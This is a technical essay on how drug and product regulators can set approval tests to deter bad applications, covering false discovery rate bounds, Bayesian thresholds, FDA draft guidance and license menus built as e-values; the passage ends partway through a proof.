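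Penalties can also discourage companies from finding out whether their products are harmful. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. The regulator can act only after launch, which they consider typical of technologies such as AI and social media. It can fine the company only with proof of harm, though it may be able to ban the product without proof.

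They find that when the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions after launch, the company spends nothing on investigating harm beforehand. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so an investigation can only expose the company to fines. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. The company could avert the ban by showing how much harm its product actually does, but the fine would then take all the profit. To get the company to investigate, the regulator has to depart from efficient decisions after launch, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

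Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that reveal more about their effects once they are under way but are expensive to undo. The regulator should sometimes promise not to review its decision. The argument for later review is stronger when the applicant can signal what it privately knows.

Because detection is uncertain and companies can lose only what they have, penalties work better alongside a test than in place of one. Earlier research that Henry and colleagues cite similarly found that combining liability with advance safety regulation improves welfare when those who cause harm can escape lawsuits.

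### Approval by lottery

*Randomizing Regulatory Approval for Diversification and Deterrence* (Manski, 2013) shows that a regulator can deter bad applications by approving similar-looking applications at random, without fees, penalties or evidence about quality. In the model, applying is costly and good activities are worth more to their owners than bad ones. The best approval rate is the highest one that still deters bad applicants, which is the application cost divided by the private benefit of a bad activity, or c/b in the notation used here.

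Suppose an application costs $10 million. A bad activity is worth $1 billion to its owner and costs society $500 million, while a good one is worth $3 billion to society and even more to its owner. If one in ten applications were good, approving everyone would lose society an average of $160 million per application. A lottery with a 1% approval rate keeps the bad applicants out, and society gains $20 million on average from each good application. If the bad activity were worth more than $3 billion to its owner, keeping bad applicants out would require an approval rate so low that good applications would cost society more than they returned on average. The regulator would then do better to approve everything or nothing.

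Manski points out that a hypothesis test is a form of randomized approval, because chance affects the results of a trial. The test is much better than a plain lottery because it gives good products a higher chance of approval. With the same numbers, a test with 1% size and 56% power deters bad applicants just as well and gains society about $1.7 billion per good application.

A plain lottery may also seem unfair, because applicants with identical applications have the same chance of approval but can receive different decisions. An American court might overturn a random refusal as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Manski replies that societies already accept random tax audits and draft lotteries. A lottery is more attractive where no informative test exists. Manski's examples of regulated activities include mergers and building permits, which regulators can't evaluate with a clinical trial.

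## Applicants who are unsure, and what their decision to apply reveals

A company about to start a clinical trial rarely knows whether its drug works. It may put the chance at about one in three, based on laboratory results, some small early trials and the opinions of its scientists. A company with such doubts can still find the trial a reasonable gamble, and some of the drugs entered this way will not work.

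### When the same test still works

Tetenov represents an unsure applicant's beliefs as a probability distribution over quality. The applicant applies if its expected profit under this distribution is positive. The regulator's expected gain is quality multiplied by the chance of passing, averaged over the same distribution. The test of size c/b remains minimax if nobody applies whose beliefs imply an expected loss for the regulator.

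Tetenov proves that this is so under two conditions. First, the applicant's benefit must be concave in quality, meaning that each further improvement adds no more benefit than the one before. A constant benefit qualifies. Second, the data must be such that, as quality rises, a small improvement does not raise the chance of passing by a growing percentage. Normally distributed estimates with a known standard error meet this second condition, as do exponentially distributed ones. The b in c/b is still the benefit from a product exactly as good as the status quo.

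The result holds because the applicant pays for every trial, while the regulator loses only when a bad product passes. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $200 million whatever the drug's quality, and the test has a size of 5%. A company thinks its drug is either one standard error worse than the status quo or one standard error better. The worse drug would pass 0.4% of the time, so the company would lose about $9.2 million on average by testing it. The better drug would pass 26% of the time and earn the company about $42 million on average. The company therefore applies only if it thinks the drug has at least an 18% chance of being the better one. The regulator would gain on average from the application even if that chance were 2%, because the worse drug rarely passes.

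Tetenov extends this comparison to every belief by dividing the applicant's average profit at each quality by the regulator's average gain at that quality. This ratio is larger for bad products than for good ones, about fourteen times as large in the example. So if the regulator's possible losses outweigh its possible gains, the applicant's losses must outweigh its gains by even more, and the applicant stays out.

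The proof also allows for applicants who would lose money by selling a bad product and who may drop their application after seeing the trial results. The test remains admissible too, because the regulator might still face applicants who are certain of their product's quality, and any other cutoff does worse with some of them.

### A doubtful product with a large prize

The result can fail when the benefit is not concave. In Tetenov's counterexample, approval is worth 0 to the applicant if quality is −1, 1 if quality is 0, and 10 if quality is 1. The trial costs 0.5, so c/b is 50%, and a test of that size approves every product whose estimated quality is above zero. The estimate has a standard error of 1, so a product of quality −1 passes about 16% of the time and one of quality 1 about 84%.

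Consider an applicant who believes that quality is −1 with probability 90% and 1 with probability 10%. The two sides expect

applicant: 0.9 × 0.159 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.841 × 10 − 0.5 ≈ +0.341

regulator: 0.9 × 0.159 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0.841 × 1 ≈ −0.059.

The applicant applies even though the product is probably bad, because a good one would earn so much, and the regulator loses on average. The size of the test depends only on what a product of quality 0 would earn, not on this larger payoff. In this example, the regulator would have to cut the size from 50% to about 27% to be safe whatever the applicant believes about the three qualities. Benefits like these are plausible wherever the best product takes most of the market.

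How strict the test should be also depends on how the regulator counts its losses. Tetenov's regulator loses in proportion to how bad a product is, so approving a borderline product causes it almost no loss. Shi and colleagues instead consider a regulator that gains a fixed amount from every effective product it approves and loses a fixed amount from every ineffective one. If the test's size is exactly c/b, an applicant who is almost sure that its product is ineffective can still break even. Nearly all approved products could then be ineffective, so this regulator usually needs a stricter test. It needs some limit on the share of approved products that are bad to work out how much stricter.

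### What paying for a trial reveals

That share, the false discovery rate, depends on the mix of products that applicants submit, which the regulator doesn't know. But the regulator can see who was willing to pay for a trial. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, use this to limit the false discovery rate without assuming the regulator has a prior.

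Let G be the probability the applicant assigns to its product being good and passing the test, and let B be the probability it assigns to the product being bad and passing.

1. A risk-neutral applicant pays for the trial only if (G + B)b ≥ c, so G + B is at least c/b.
2. A bad product passes with probability at most α, so B is at most α.
3. The probability that an approved product is bad is B/(G + B), which is therefore at most α divided by c/b, or αb/c.

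If a trial costs 10, approval is worth 25 and the test's size is 10%, an applicant needs at least a 40% chance of approval to break even. The chance that the product is bad and still gets approved is at most 10%, so the false discovery rate is at most 10/40, or 25%. To cap that rate at a chosen target, a regulator can set the test's size to the target multiplied by the ratio of trial cost to benefit, c/b.

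Shi and colleagues tighten the second step. B can equal α only if the applicant is certain that its product is bad, and such an applicant wouldn't apply when α is below c/b. Let q be the probability that the applicant assigns to its product being bad, and let P be the power of the test. The applicant expects to pass with probability qα + (1 − q)P. Setting this to at least c/b and solving for q gives

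q ≤ (P − c/b) / (P − α) ≤ (1 − c/b) / (1 − α).

The last expression assumes that good products always pass, so the regulator can use it without knowing the test's power. With the same numbers it equals 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, so an applicant who pays 10 for a test at the 10% level with a prize of 25 must believe that its product has at least a one in three chance of being good.

Because B equals qα, the limit on q multiplies the earlier bound:

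false discovery rate ≤ αb/c × (b − c) / ((1 − α)b).

This lowers the bound from 25% to 16.7%. If the regulator knows that the test has only 80% power, it can infer that the applicant was more confident in its product when it applied. The applicant's prior probability that the product is bad is then at most 57%, and the false discovery rate is at most 14.3%.

The table shows how the bounds change with the size of the test when the cost is 10 and the benefit is 25.

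| Size | Highest prior probability of a bad product | Bound of Bates and colleagues | Bound of Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 25% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 86% | 75% | 64.3% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 40%, which is c/b, applying tells the regulator nothing, because even someone certain of having a bad product breaks even.

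A regulator with fixed gains and losses can also use the bound to decide how strict to be. Shi and colleagues show that a test is minimax for this regulator exactly when the highest possible false discovery rate is no more than the gain from a good approval divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a bad one. If the loss is three times the gain, the limit is 25%. When good products always pass, the test can then have a size of up to about 14%, compared with 40% if applicants know their products' quality.

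These limits apply to approved products as a group. A product that barely passes is more likely to be bad than one that passes easily. Suppose good products have a true effect of two standard errors, and applicants are as doubtful as the 10% test allows. Then about 14% of all approved products are bad, but about 41% of those with a p-value just under 10% are bad. Bates and colleagues leave open whether the decision to apply can also limit the probability that a product with a particular p-value is bad.

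### Why no smaller bound is safe

Shi and colleagues prove that their bound cannot be lowered without further assumptions about the applicants. For any test size below c/b at which good products are worth testing, some belief makes an applicant exactly break even, and an applicant with that belief reaches the bound given the test's power.

If 300 applicants each correctly believe that their product is bad with probability two thirds, then on average 200 products are bad and 100 are good. If good products always pass the 10% test, the regulator approves 20 bad products and 100 good ones, so 16.7% of the approved products are bad. The 120 approvals bring in 3,000, which is what the 300 trials cost.

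A single population of applicants can also bring the false discovery rate close to the bound at many different test sizes. This happens if each loosening of the test brings in a new group that just breaks even and greatly outnumbers everyone who was already applying. Shi and colleagues simulate 20 such groups, each making up 99% of applicants when it enters. At the test sizes where new groups enter, the rate is never more than 0.2 percentage points below the bound.

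In most pools of applicants, the share of approved products that are bad will be below the bound. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs 1, approval is worth 100, and a good product has a true effect of one standard error. Only 1% of companies are promising, with an 80% chance of having a good product. The rest know that their products are bad. When the test's size is just below 1%, only promising companies apply, and fewer than 3% of approved products are bad, although the bound is close to 100%. At 1%, the other companies break even, and if they all apply, about 93% of approved products are bad.

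The bound warns the regulator before the test reaches that point, while the record of past approvals still looks good.

### Risk aversion and uncertain rewards

The bound also holds for applicants who dislike risk. They need a higher chance of approval than c/b before they apply, so their decision to apply reveals more confidence. When approval is worth the same for good and bad products, the regulator can replace c/b in the formulas with the chance of approval at which applying and not applying give the applicant the same expected utility.

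The difference can be large for a small company. With the $10 million trial and the $1 billion benefit, a test of size 0.5% limits the false discovery rate to about 50% if applicants are risk-neutral. If all applicants are like the earlier $50 million company, which needs at least a 6.8% chance of approval to apply, the same test limits the rate to about 7%.

Risk aversion also reduces the effect of a larger prize. Shi and colleagues compare prizes of 25 and 100 for applicants with a wealth of 20 who face a trial cost of 10. For risk-neutral applicants, the larger prize lowers the break-even chance from 40% to 10%. For the most risk-averse applicants they consider, it falls only from about 51% to 22%. A regulator that underestimates risk aversion may set a test so strict that nobody applies.

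Real applicants don't know exactly how much approval will earn them, so Shi and colleagues let the reward vary at random and depend on quality. They assume that good products tend to earn at least as much as bad ones, and that, for a product of given quality, the reward is independent of the trial result. The randomness makes no difference to a risk-neutral applicant, but it lowers the value of approval for a risk-averse one. If the small company were equally likely to earn nothing or $2 billion, instead of being certain to earn $1 billion, its break-even chance would rise from 6.8% to about 11%.

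A gap between what good and bad products earn can help when it comes from bad products earning less, because doubtful applicants then have less reason to apply and the bound falls. It can hurt when it comes from good products earning more, because the higher reward draws in doubtful applicants, as in Tetenov's counterexample.

Suppose an ineffective drug would earn $100 million and an effective one $1 billion, the trial costs $10 million, and the test has 5% size and 80% power. A company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't apply. But a company that gives its drug only a 0.63% chance of being effective expects to break even. If every applicant were like this, about 91% of approved drugs would be ineffective. To get a safe figure from the simple formula αb/c, the regulator must set b to what a good product would earn, not what a borderline one would.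 Here the formula then gives 5, which is not a useful limit, because 5% of $1 billion is five times the cost of the trial.

### Overconfident applicants

In all these results, the probability that a product is bad comes from the applicant's own belief. If that belief is wrong, the bound limits only the share of bad approvals that the applicant expects, and the actual share can be much higher. Tetenov explicitly assumes in his lecture slides that the regulator considers applicants' beliefs "rational" and would adopt them if it knew them. Hossain and colleagues use the same number for a product's true effectiveness and its owner's belief, which rules out overconfidence. Shi and colleagues also treat each applicant's belief as the true probability in a later model where applicants choose among several contracts.

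In the earlier example, a trial costs 10, approval is worth 25, and a bad product has a 10% chance of passing. If good products always pass, a company that believes its product has a 60% chance of being good expects a 64% chance of approval, so it applies. If a hundred companies believe this but only five of their products are good, the regulator approves the five good products and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 bad ones. About 66% of approved products are then bad, about four times the 16.7% that the sharper bound allows.

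These companies also lose money, spending 1,000 on trials and earning about 363. Bates and colleagues prove that if the false discovery rate exceeds αb/c, the applicants as a group must lose money on average, whatever they believed. The proof uses actual frequencies instead of beliefs. If applicants at least recover their trial costs, the regulator must have approved at least c/b products per application. It approves at most α bad products per application, so the share of approved products that are bad is at most αb/c.

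By the same reasoning, if applicants recover only half of what they spend on trials, the regulator may approve only half as many products per application, and the bound doubles from 25% to 50%.

Bates and colleagues argue that this makes it possible to check the beliefs behind the bound. Applicants whose false discovery rate stayed above the bound would lose money in proportion to the number of trials they ran. Pharmaceutical companies stay in business even though they also have research costs to cover, so Bates and colleagues conclude that these companies can't be systematically losing money on their trials.

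This argument works well for an established industry as a whole, but less well for any part of it. Suppose another hundred companies, all with good products, join the overconfident ones. The applicants together now make a healthy profit, and only about 8% of approved products are bad. Among the overconfident companies' approved products, 66% are still bad. A regulator that looked only at the industry's total profit would miss this.

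Start-ups are also harder to judge by their profits. Those that fail disappear, and their investors absorb the losses, so a regulator that looks only at the surviving companies will overestimate how profitable trials are. If a few very successful products earn most of the money, it may take many years to tell whether the other trials were worth running. A new industry may have no record of profits.

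The share of approved products that are bad can exceed the bound even if companies are right on average. Suppose every product has a 20% chance of being good, but half of the companies estimate the chance at 5% and the other half at 35%, so the average estimate is correct. With the same costs and the same test, a company applies only if its estimate is at least one third, so only the companies that estimate 35% apply. Per hundred applications, the regulator approves 20 good products and 8 bad ones. Nearly 29% of the approved products are bad, which is above both the 16.7% and the 25% bound. The companies that apply are the ones that overestimated their products, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize.

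## Fixed error rates compared with posterior probabilities

A regulator can limit the false discovery rate without a prior by relying on what applicants reveal when they pay for a trial. Many statisticians would have the regulator decide more directly, by approving a product when the posterior probability that it is good is high enough. These statisticians are Bayesians, and they call methods based on fixed error rates frequentist.

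### The case for posterior probabilities

Once a trial is over, the regulator wants to know how likely the drug is to work. They can read this directly from the posterior probability, but not from the size of the test.

A posterior also reflects evidence from outside the trial. If a drug has worked well in adults, a regulator reviewing it for children has some reason to expect a benefit, but a standard test of the children's trial does not use the adult results. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, favors treating the prior as information available before the study, not as a subjective belief. Statisticians already use such information informally in conventional trials, for example when they decide how many patients to enroll.

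A Bayesian regulator can also adjust its threshold to the stakes. In *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, Gelman (2024) compares two rules for adopting an innovation at cost C. Let s be the standard error of the trial's estimate, and let the prior for the benefit be centered on zero with standard deviation σ₀. The Bayesian rule is to adopt the innovation when the estimate exceeds C(1 + (s/σ₀)²). The significance rule is to adopt it when the estimate exceeds As, where A is often 2.

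Suppose C = 1 and σ₀ = 2. In a precise trial with s = 0.25, the Bayesian rule requires an estimate of about 1.02 and the significance rule only 0.5, so the significance rule adopts some innovations that are almost certainly worth less than they cost. In a rough trial with s = 2, the Bayesian rule requires 2 and the significance rule 4. A frequentist can fix the first problem by testing whether the benefit exceeds C instead of zero, but the significance rule will still require a higher estimate than the Bayesian rule in the rough trial. A deterrent cutoff has the same form as the significance rule, with A set by c/b, because the owner of a borderline product cares about its chance of passing, which depends on how many standard errors above the true benefit the estimate must be.

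Bayesians also object to frequentist adjustments for how often researchers look at their data. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Perspective on the Proposed FDA Guidelines for Adaptive Clinical Trials* cites the statistician Francis Anscombe, who held that the interpretation of a trial should depend on what researchers observed, not on what they might have observed. This principle is reasonable for interpreting a finished trial. But an applicant decides whether to pay for a trial before there are any results, and its decision depends on every result the trial might produce. A regulator who wants to influence that decision has to consider those possible results too.

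### A different test for each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate how strict tests for drug approval should be to minimize expected harm to patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires a one-sided size of 2.5%, which corresponds to 5% for a two-sided test. Isakov and colleagues recommend sizes of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

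Montazerhodjat and Lo's working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015) sets out the method. Patients suffer side effects for nothing if the regulator approves an ineffective drug, and they go on suffering from the disease if it refuses an effective one. To measure the severity of a disease, Montazerhodjat and Lo add its yearly deaths to the years that people live with disability because of it, weighted by how disabling it is, and divide the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. The result is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They use 0.07 for the side effects of every drug, based on national data on harm from medical treatment.

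The calculation includes harm during the trial as well. Patients in the trial may receive a useless drug with side effects, and if the drug works, a longer trial delays it for everyone. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume a 50% chance that the drug works, and then find the number of patients and the cutoff that together minimize expected harm. For a given number of patients, the best cutoff in standard errors is

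m/2 − ln(K)/m,

where m is the true effect of a drug that works, in standard errors, and K is the expected harm from refusing every drug divided by the expected harm from approving every drug. For pancreatic cancer, K is about 10 and m is about 2.8, so the cutoff is only about 0.6. The working paper covers 25 diseases, including these:

| Disease | Severity | Best size | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
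| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% | 2,447 |

The best trials are large enough that power exceeds 98% for all but one of the 25 diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculate what kind of disease would make a conventional trial, with 2.5% size and 90% power, the best choice. It would have a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, making it much milder and rarer than most of the diseases they study.

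The argument for treating these diseases differently is strong because someone dying of pancreatic cancer has little to lose from a drug that turns out not to work. But the exact figures depend heavily on the prior. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% would raise the best size from 27.9% to 51.2%, partly because the best trial would also be smaller. By the same formula, lowering the probability to 20% would reduce the best size to about 7%.

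The calculation assumes this prior stays the same when the size of the test changes. If the FDA adopted a 27.9% test, a company that knew its drug was useless would profit from a trial whenever approval was worth more than 3.6 times the trial cost. If enough such companies applied, the chance that a drug in a trial works would drop below 50%, and the 27.9% test would no longer be the best one by the paper's own standard. If the chance fell to 20%, the best size would be 7%, which would deter companies with useless drugs as long as approval was worth less than about fourteen times the trial cost.

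Andrew Lo expects a more welcome response from applicants. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017), he argues that approving more therapies for dire conditions would encourage companies to develop more innovative ones. This is plausible, since a looser test also makes good drugs more profitable. The model leaves out both responses, so it can't show which is larger.

### A posterior can also be a commitment

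Whether a regulator uses posterior probabilities or fixed error rates is a separate question from whether it commits to a rule. A regulator can announce a posterior threshold and keep to it, or it can calculate p-values and then waive the significance threshold for a drug that looks promising.

Approving products whose posterior probability of being good exceeds an announced threshold is a hypothesis test with its own type I error rate. Suppose that good products all have the same true effect, and that a 5% test would have 80% power to detect it. A regulator with a 50% prior who approves when the posterior exceeds 94% is running a 1% test. A regulator with a prior of one in 21 and a threshold of 42% is running the same test. Applicants care only about their chance of approval, so the two rules deter bad applications equally well. Bates and colleagues note that if the regulator in their model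 had a prior, it would still move first and have to anticipate how applicants respond.

The FDA's latest guidance on Bayesian methods combines posteriors with rules set in advance. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a draft, published for comment in January 2026, and its recommendations aren't binding. It covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. The usual criterion for success in such a trial is that the posterior probability of a sufficiently large benefit exceeds some threshold. The FDA describes three ways to choose that threshold:

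- The company can set it so that the type I error rate stays at a chosen level, usually 2.5%. This suits trials that use Bayesian methods to manage a complicated design and not to bring in outside evidence.
- If the prior accurately summarizes the existing evidence, the company and the FDA can interpret the posterior directly. A 98% probability that the drug works leaves a 2% probability that it doesn't, and they can discuss whether that is low enough for the disease in question.
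- They can weigh the consequences of each mistake, as Isakov and colleagues do, taking account of how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist.

Under the first method, the trial deters bad applications as well as a classical 2.5% test does. Under the other two, the size can be almost anything, because a favorable prior can supply much of the evidence needed for approval. Rebyota, a treatment that prevents recurrent *C. difficile* infections, won approval in 2022 after an analysis that combined its main trial with an earlier, smaller one. Suppose an earlier trial put a drug's effect at two standard errors above zero. The regulator weights that trial equally with a new, equally large one and approves the drug if the probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%. A drug with no effect then has a 22% chance of passing after the new trial. If the earlier trial counts for half as much,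 the chance is about 8%.

The FDA acknowledges that borrowing evidence usually raises the type I error rate, but it advises against using the increase to measure the prior's influence. One reason it gives is that a prior that assumes some benefit shouldn't be judged by what happens when there is none. But if a company knows its drug doesn't work, the case with no benefit is the one it considers.

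The problem is smaller if we calculate the chance of passing before either trial. A drug with no effect then has at most a 2.5% chance, because the two trials together amount to one larger trial. But this is true only if the company must include the first trial whatever its result. The FDA asks companies to specify the prior in advance, consider evidence against the drug, and explain how they avoided selecting favorable studies. These requirements make the posterior more accurate and also keep a bad application from becoming profitable.

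Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that companies must justify a Bayesian design with explicit success criteria and an advance study of how the design would perform. However, the FDA's draft commits the company more than the agency. It describes success criteria as a basis for discussing whether the results could contribute to the evidence needed for approval, but doesn't promise to approve every drug that meets them or refuse every drug that doesn't.

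### What a regulator loses without commitment

This can matter a lot, as an example with numbers from Bates and colleagues shows. A trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and the test has 5% size and 80% power. There are twenty bad products for each good one, and owners know which kind they have. Suppose the regulator gains 1 from approving a good product, loses 1 from approving a bad one, and sees only whether a product passed. The regulator therefore wants to approve a product whenever the posterior probability that the product is good exceeds one half.

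If the regulator makes no commitment and judges each product when its test result arrives, it can't sustain a policy of either approving or refusing every product that passes. If it approves them all, all owners of bad products apply. A product that passes then has only a 44% chance of being good, so the regulator would rather refuse it. But if applicants expect refusal, owners of bad products stay away. Any product that passes must then be good, so the regulator would rather approve it.

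In equilibrium, neither side has a reason to change its behavior. Owners of bad products are indifferent about applying if the regulator approves 20% of the products that pass, because a bad product passes 5% of the time and so has a 1% chance of approval overall. The regulator is indifferent about approving products that pass if equal numbers of good and bad ones do. For each good product, an average of 0.8 good products pass, and 0.8 bad ones pass if sixteen of the twenty bad products are tested. So 80% of bad applicants enter, the regulator approves 20% of passes, and its gains and losses cancel out, leaving it with the same result as if it refused everything.

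Another possible outcome is that nobody applies because everyone expects refusal, which again gives the regulator a payoff of zero. This outcome is fragile because the owner of a good product would apply if it thought even 1.25% of passes led to approval, while the owner of a bad one would need 20%. A regulator that received an unexpected application would therefore have reason to think the product was good, and to approve it if it passed.

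If the regulator commits to approving slightly less than 20% of the products that pass, chosen at random, no owner of a bad product applies. Each good product has nearly a 16% chance of approval, so the regulator nets about 0.16 per good product. It has to refuse about four out of five passing products even though it knows they are all good.

Refusing good products at random is wasteful, and a regulator who sees the exact estimate can do better. The table compares the four cases, assuming normally distributed estimates.

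| What the regulator sees | Does it commit? | Bad applicants who enter | Net gain per good product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | No | 80% | 0 |
| Pass or fail | Yes | None | 0.16 |
| Exact estimate | No | 74% | 0.42 |
| Exact estimate | Yes | None | 0.56 |

In this example, the extra information is worth more than commitment, which supports the Bayesian argument for using all the evidence, but commitment still helps. In both of the last two rows, a bad product passes the regulator's cutoff about 1% of the time. Without commitment, the regulator is this strict only because many of the products in trials are bad. If the bad products disappeared, it would relax the cutoff and they would come back. A regulator that commits can keep the strict cutoff after they have gone.

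A committed Bayesian regulator won't always want to deter bad applications. If it sees only pass or fail and approves every pass, it nets 0.8 − 0.05r, where r is the number of bad products per good one. Deterrence nets 0.16, so when r is below 12.8 the regulator does better by accepting some bad approvals in return for approving more good products. When r is between 12.8 and 16, it would do better to commit to deterrence, but an uncommitted regulator approves every pass because the posterior probability that a passing product is good is still above one half. At r = 15, for example, the uncommitted regulator nets 0.05 instead of 0.16. A regulator that sees the exact estimate and can choose any cutoff should deter bad applications when r is above about 5.5.

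### How strict a committed Bayesian should be

In that example every bad product does the same harm, so the regulator either lets them all in or keeps them all out. Tetenov considers a Bayesian regulator who faces products of every quality and whose gain or loss is proportional to quality. He proves that if any potential applicants have good products, this regulator always chooses a test with a lower cutoff, and so a larger size, than the deterrent test, which has size c/b.

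Lowering the cutoff slightly from the deterrent test attracts only applicants whose products are barely worse than the status quo. Those products do almost no harm, and few of them pass. Every good product also gets a somewhat better chance of approval, so a small enough reduction is always worthwhile. As the cutoff falls further, worse products enter and the harm grows until it outweighs the gain.

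Tetenov also proves that the Bayesian cutoff approaches the deterrent cutoff as the share of bad products among potential applicants approaches 100%. When enough bad products are only slightly worse than the status quo, loosening the deterrent cutoff even a little lets in too many of them. A very pessimistic Bayesian regulator would therefore use nearly the same test as a regulator who refuses to use a prior.

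These results apply to a regulator who anticipates that applicants will respond to the cutoff. In the lecture slides, Tetenov contrasts this with updating a prior over all potential products, as if everyone would apply regardless of the rule. The table below shows how much the two approaches can differ. It assumes that c/b is 5%, that good products have a true effect of two standard errors, and that the true effects of bad products are spread evenly between zero and two standard errors below zero.

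| Bad products per good one | Best size if everyone applied regardless | Best size when applicants respond |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 5.3% |

A regulator who allows for the applicants' response never needs a test size below 5%. With a thousand bad products for each good one, a regulator who ignores that response uses a test about thirteen times as strict as necessary, because they are trying to catch bad products that their owners would never have tested. If the pool got worse still, this regulator would eventually refuse almost everything, much as the minimax regulator does in a game against nature.

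The last column also shows that full deterrence can be much too strict when bad products are less common. With twenty bad products per good one, the best size is 14%, which lets in products up to about 0.57 standard errors worse than the status quo. A regulator using the 5% test would keep these products out but approve fewer good ones.

### Why the prior is hard to learn

Choosing among the rows of that table requires knowing how many bad products applicants could submit, but the regulator has no records of the applicants the current test deters. If a regulator fully deters bad applications in the $10 million example, its records look the same whether there are two bad products per good one or two thousand. It should relax the test in the first case but not in the second. If it used its records as a prior, it would conclude that all products are good and approve everything, including the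 bad products that applicants would then submit.

Montazerhodjat and Lo argue that the FDA is uniquely placed to form good priors because it sees confidential information from across the industry. From this, it learns which kinds of drugs tend to fail. But it learns little about ideas that nobody developed because they had no realistic chance of approval, and some of these would become worth testing if the approval threshold were lowered.

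A prior based on past success can also change what companies submit. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) raises the concern that such priors could push research toward fields with good records, like the cancer drug pembrolizumab against solid tumors. Suppose half the past candidates in a field worked, and the regulator approves any new one whose posterior probability of working exceeds one half. With the trial from the earlier example, this rule would approve about 11% of ineffective products. Testing an ineffective product would then bring its owner $107 million on average, before subtracting the $10 million trial cost. As companies took advantage of this, the field's success rate would fall and the prior would become wrong.

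One response is to keep updating the prior as applicants adjust. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) acknowledges that the distribution of drug effects may shift when companies respond to a looser policy. It argues that a Bayesian method will control errors more accurately once the policy has been in place long enough for the situation to settle. That may be true, but the regulator will have approved some of the new bad products by then. The updated prior also describes applicants under the new policy, so the regulator would face the same uncertainty if it wanted to relax the test again.

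The regulator could instead base its prior on a judgment about where ideas come from. Good ideas are scarce, which supports a pessimistic prior in fields where anyone can make a proposal, and Tetenov adds that improvements may become harder to find as people put the good ideas into practice. The argument is less persuasive in a field where a candidate treatment must survive years of laboratory work before anyone can test it on patients.

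A Bayesian regulator who is unsure how many bad products are in the pool can put a prior on that number, and may still choose deterrence. With the exact estimate and the $10 million trial, deterrence nets 0.56 per good product however many bad products there are. If the regulator believes there are two bad products per good one, its best choice is a size of about 6.4%, which nets 0.70. If there are actually fifty, the same test loses 2.4 per good product. Because the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of bad products, the regulator only needs the average of its estimates. If it gives a 90% chance to two and a 10% chance to fifty, the average is 6.8. Deterrence is the better policy when the average is above about 5.5, so the regulator should deter bad applications even though it is 90% sure that a looser test would do better.

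## Letting applicants choose how their evidence will be rewarded

To set a deterrent test, the regulator needs to know the approval benefit, which the applicant often knows better. Bates and colleagues therefore let the applicant choose, before the trial, how much profit it may make under each possible result.

They call such a schedule a license function. The regulator publishes a menu of license functions. An applicant that participates picks one, pays the trial cost c and runs the trial. If it picked f and the trial produces the result Z, it may earn at most f(Z) from the product. Ordinary approval is a menu with a single license function, which allows no earnings after a failed trial and everything the product can earn after a successful one.

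### Licenses as e-values

Suppose a $10 million trial can have three results. The table shows the probability of each result and two licenses that a company might choose.

| Result | Chance, ineffective drug | Chance, effective drug | Graded license | All-or-nothing license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 70% | 20% | $2.9 million | $0 |
| Fair | 25% | 30% | $12 million | $0 |
| Good | 5% | 50% | $100 million | $200 million |

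A company with an ineffective drug just breaks even under either license. On average, it earns 0.7 × 2.86 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.05 × 100 = $10 million under the graded license and 0.05 × 200 = $10 million under the all-or-nothing license. A company with an effective drug can earn about $54 million on average under the graded license and $100 million under the all-or-nothing license.

Dividing each license by the trial cost gives scores of about 0.29, 1.2 and 10 for the graded license, and 0, 0 and 20 for the all-or-nothing license. Both sets of scores are e-values, which are scores for the evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 when the product is bad. The graded scores are also likelihood ratios. For example, a good result scores 10 because it is ten times as likely with an effective drug as with an ineffective one.

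A high e-value is strong evidence because bad products rarely score that high. If more than 5% of them scored 20 or higher, their average score would exceed the limit of 1. In *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, Koning (2024) therefore interprets an e-value of 20 as a rejection of the null hypothesis at the 5% level, and an e-value of 100 as one at the 1% level. A classical 5% test is an e-value that can only be 0 or 20, like the all-or-nothing license.

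Bates and colleagues prove that bad applicants cannot profit if and only if every license on the menu, divided by c, is an e-value. If E = f(Z)/c, the applicant's profit is f(Z) − c = c(E − 1).

1. If E is an e-value, its average is at most 1 for every bad product. The average profit is therefore at most zero, whichever license the applicant picks.
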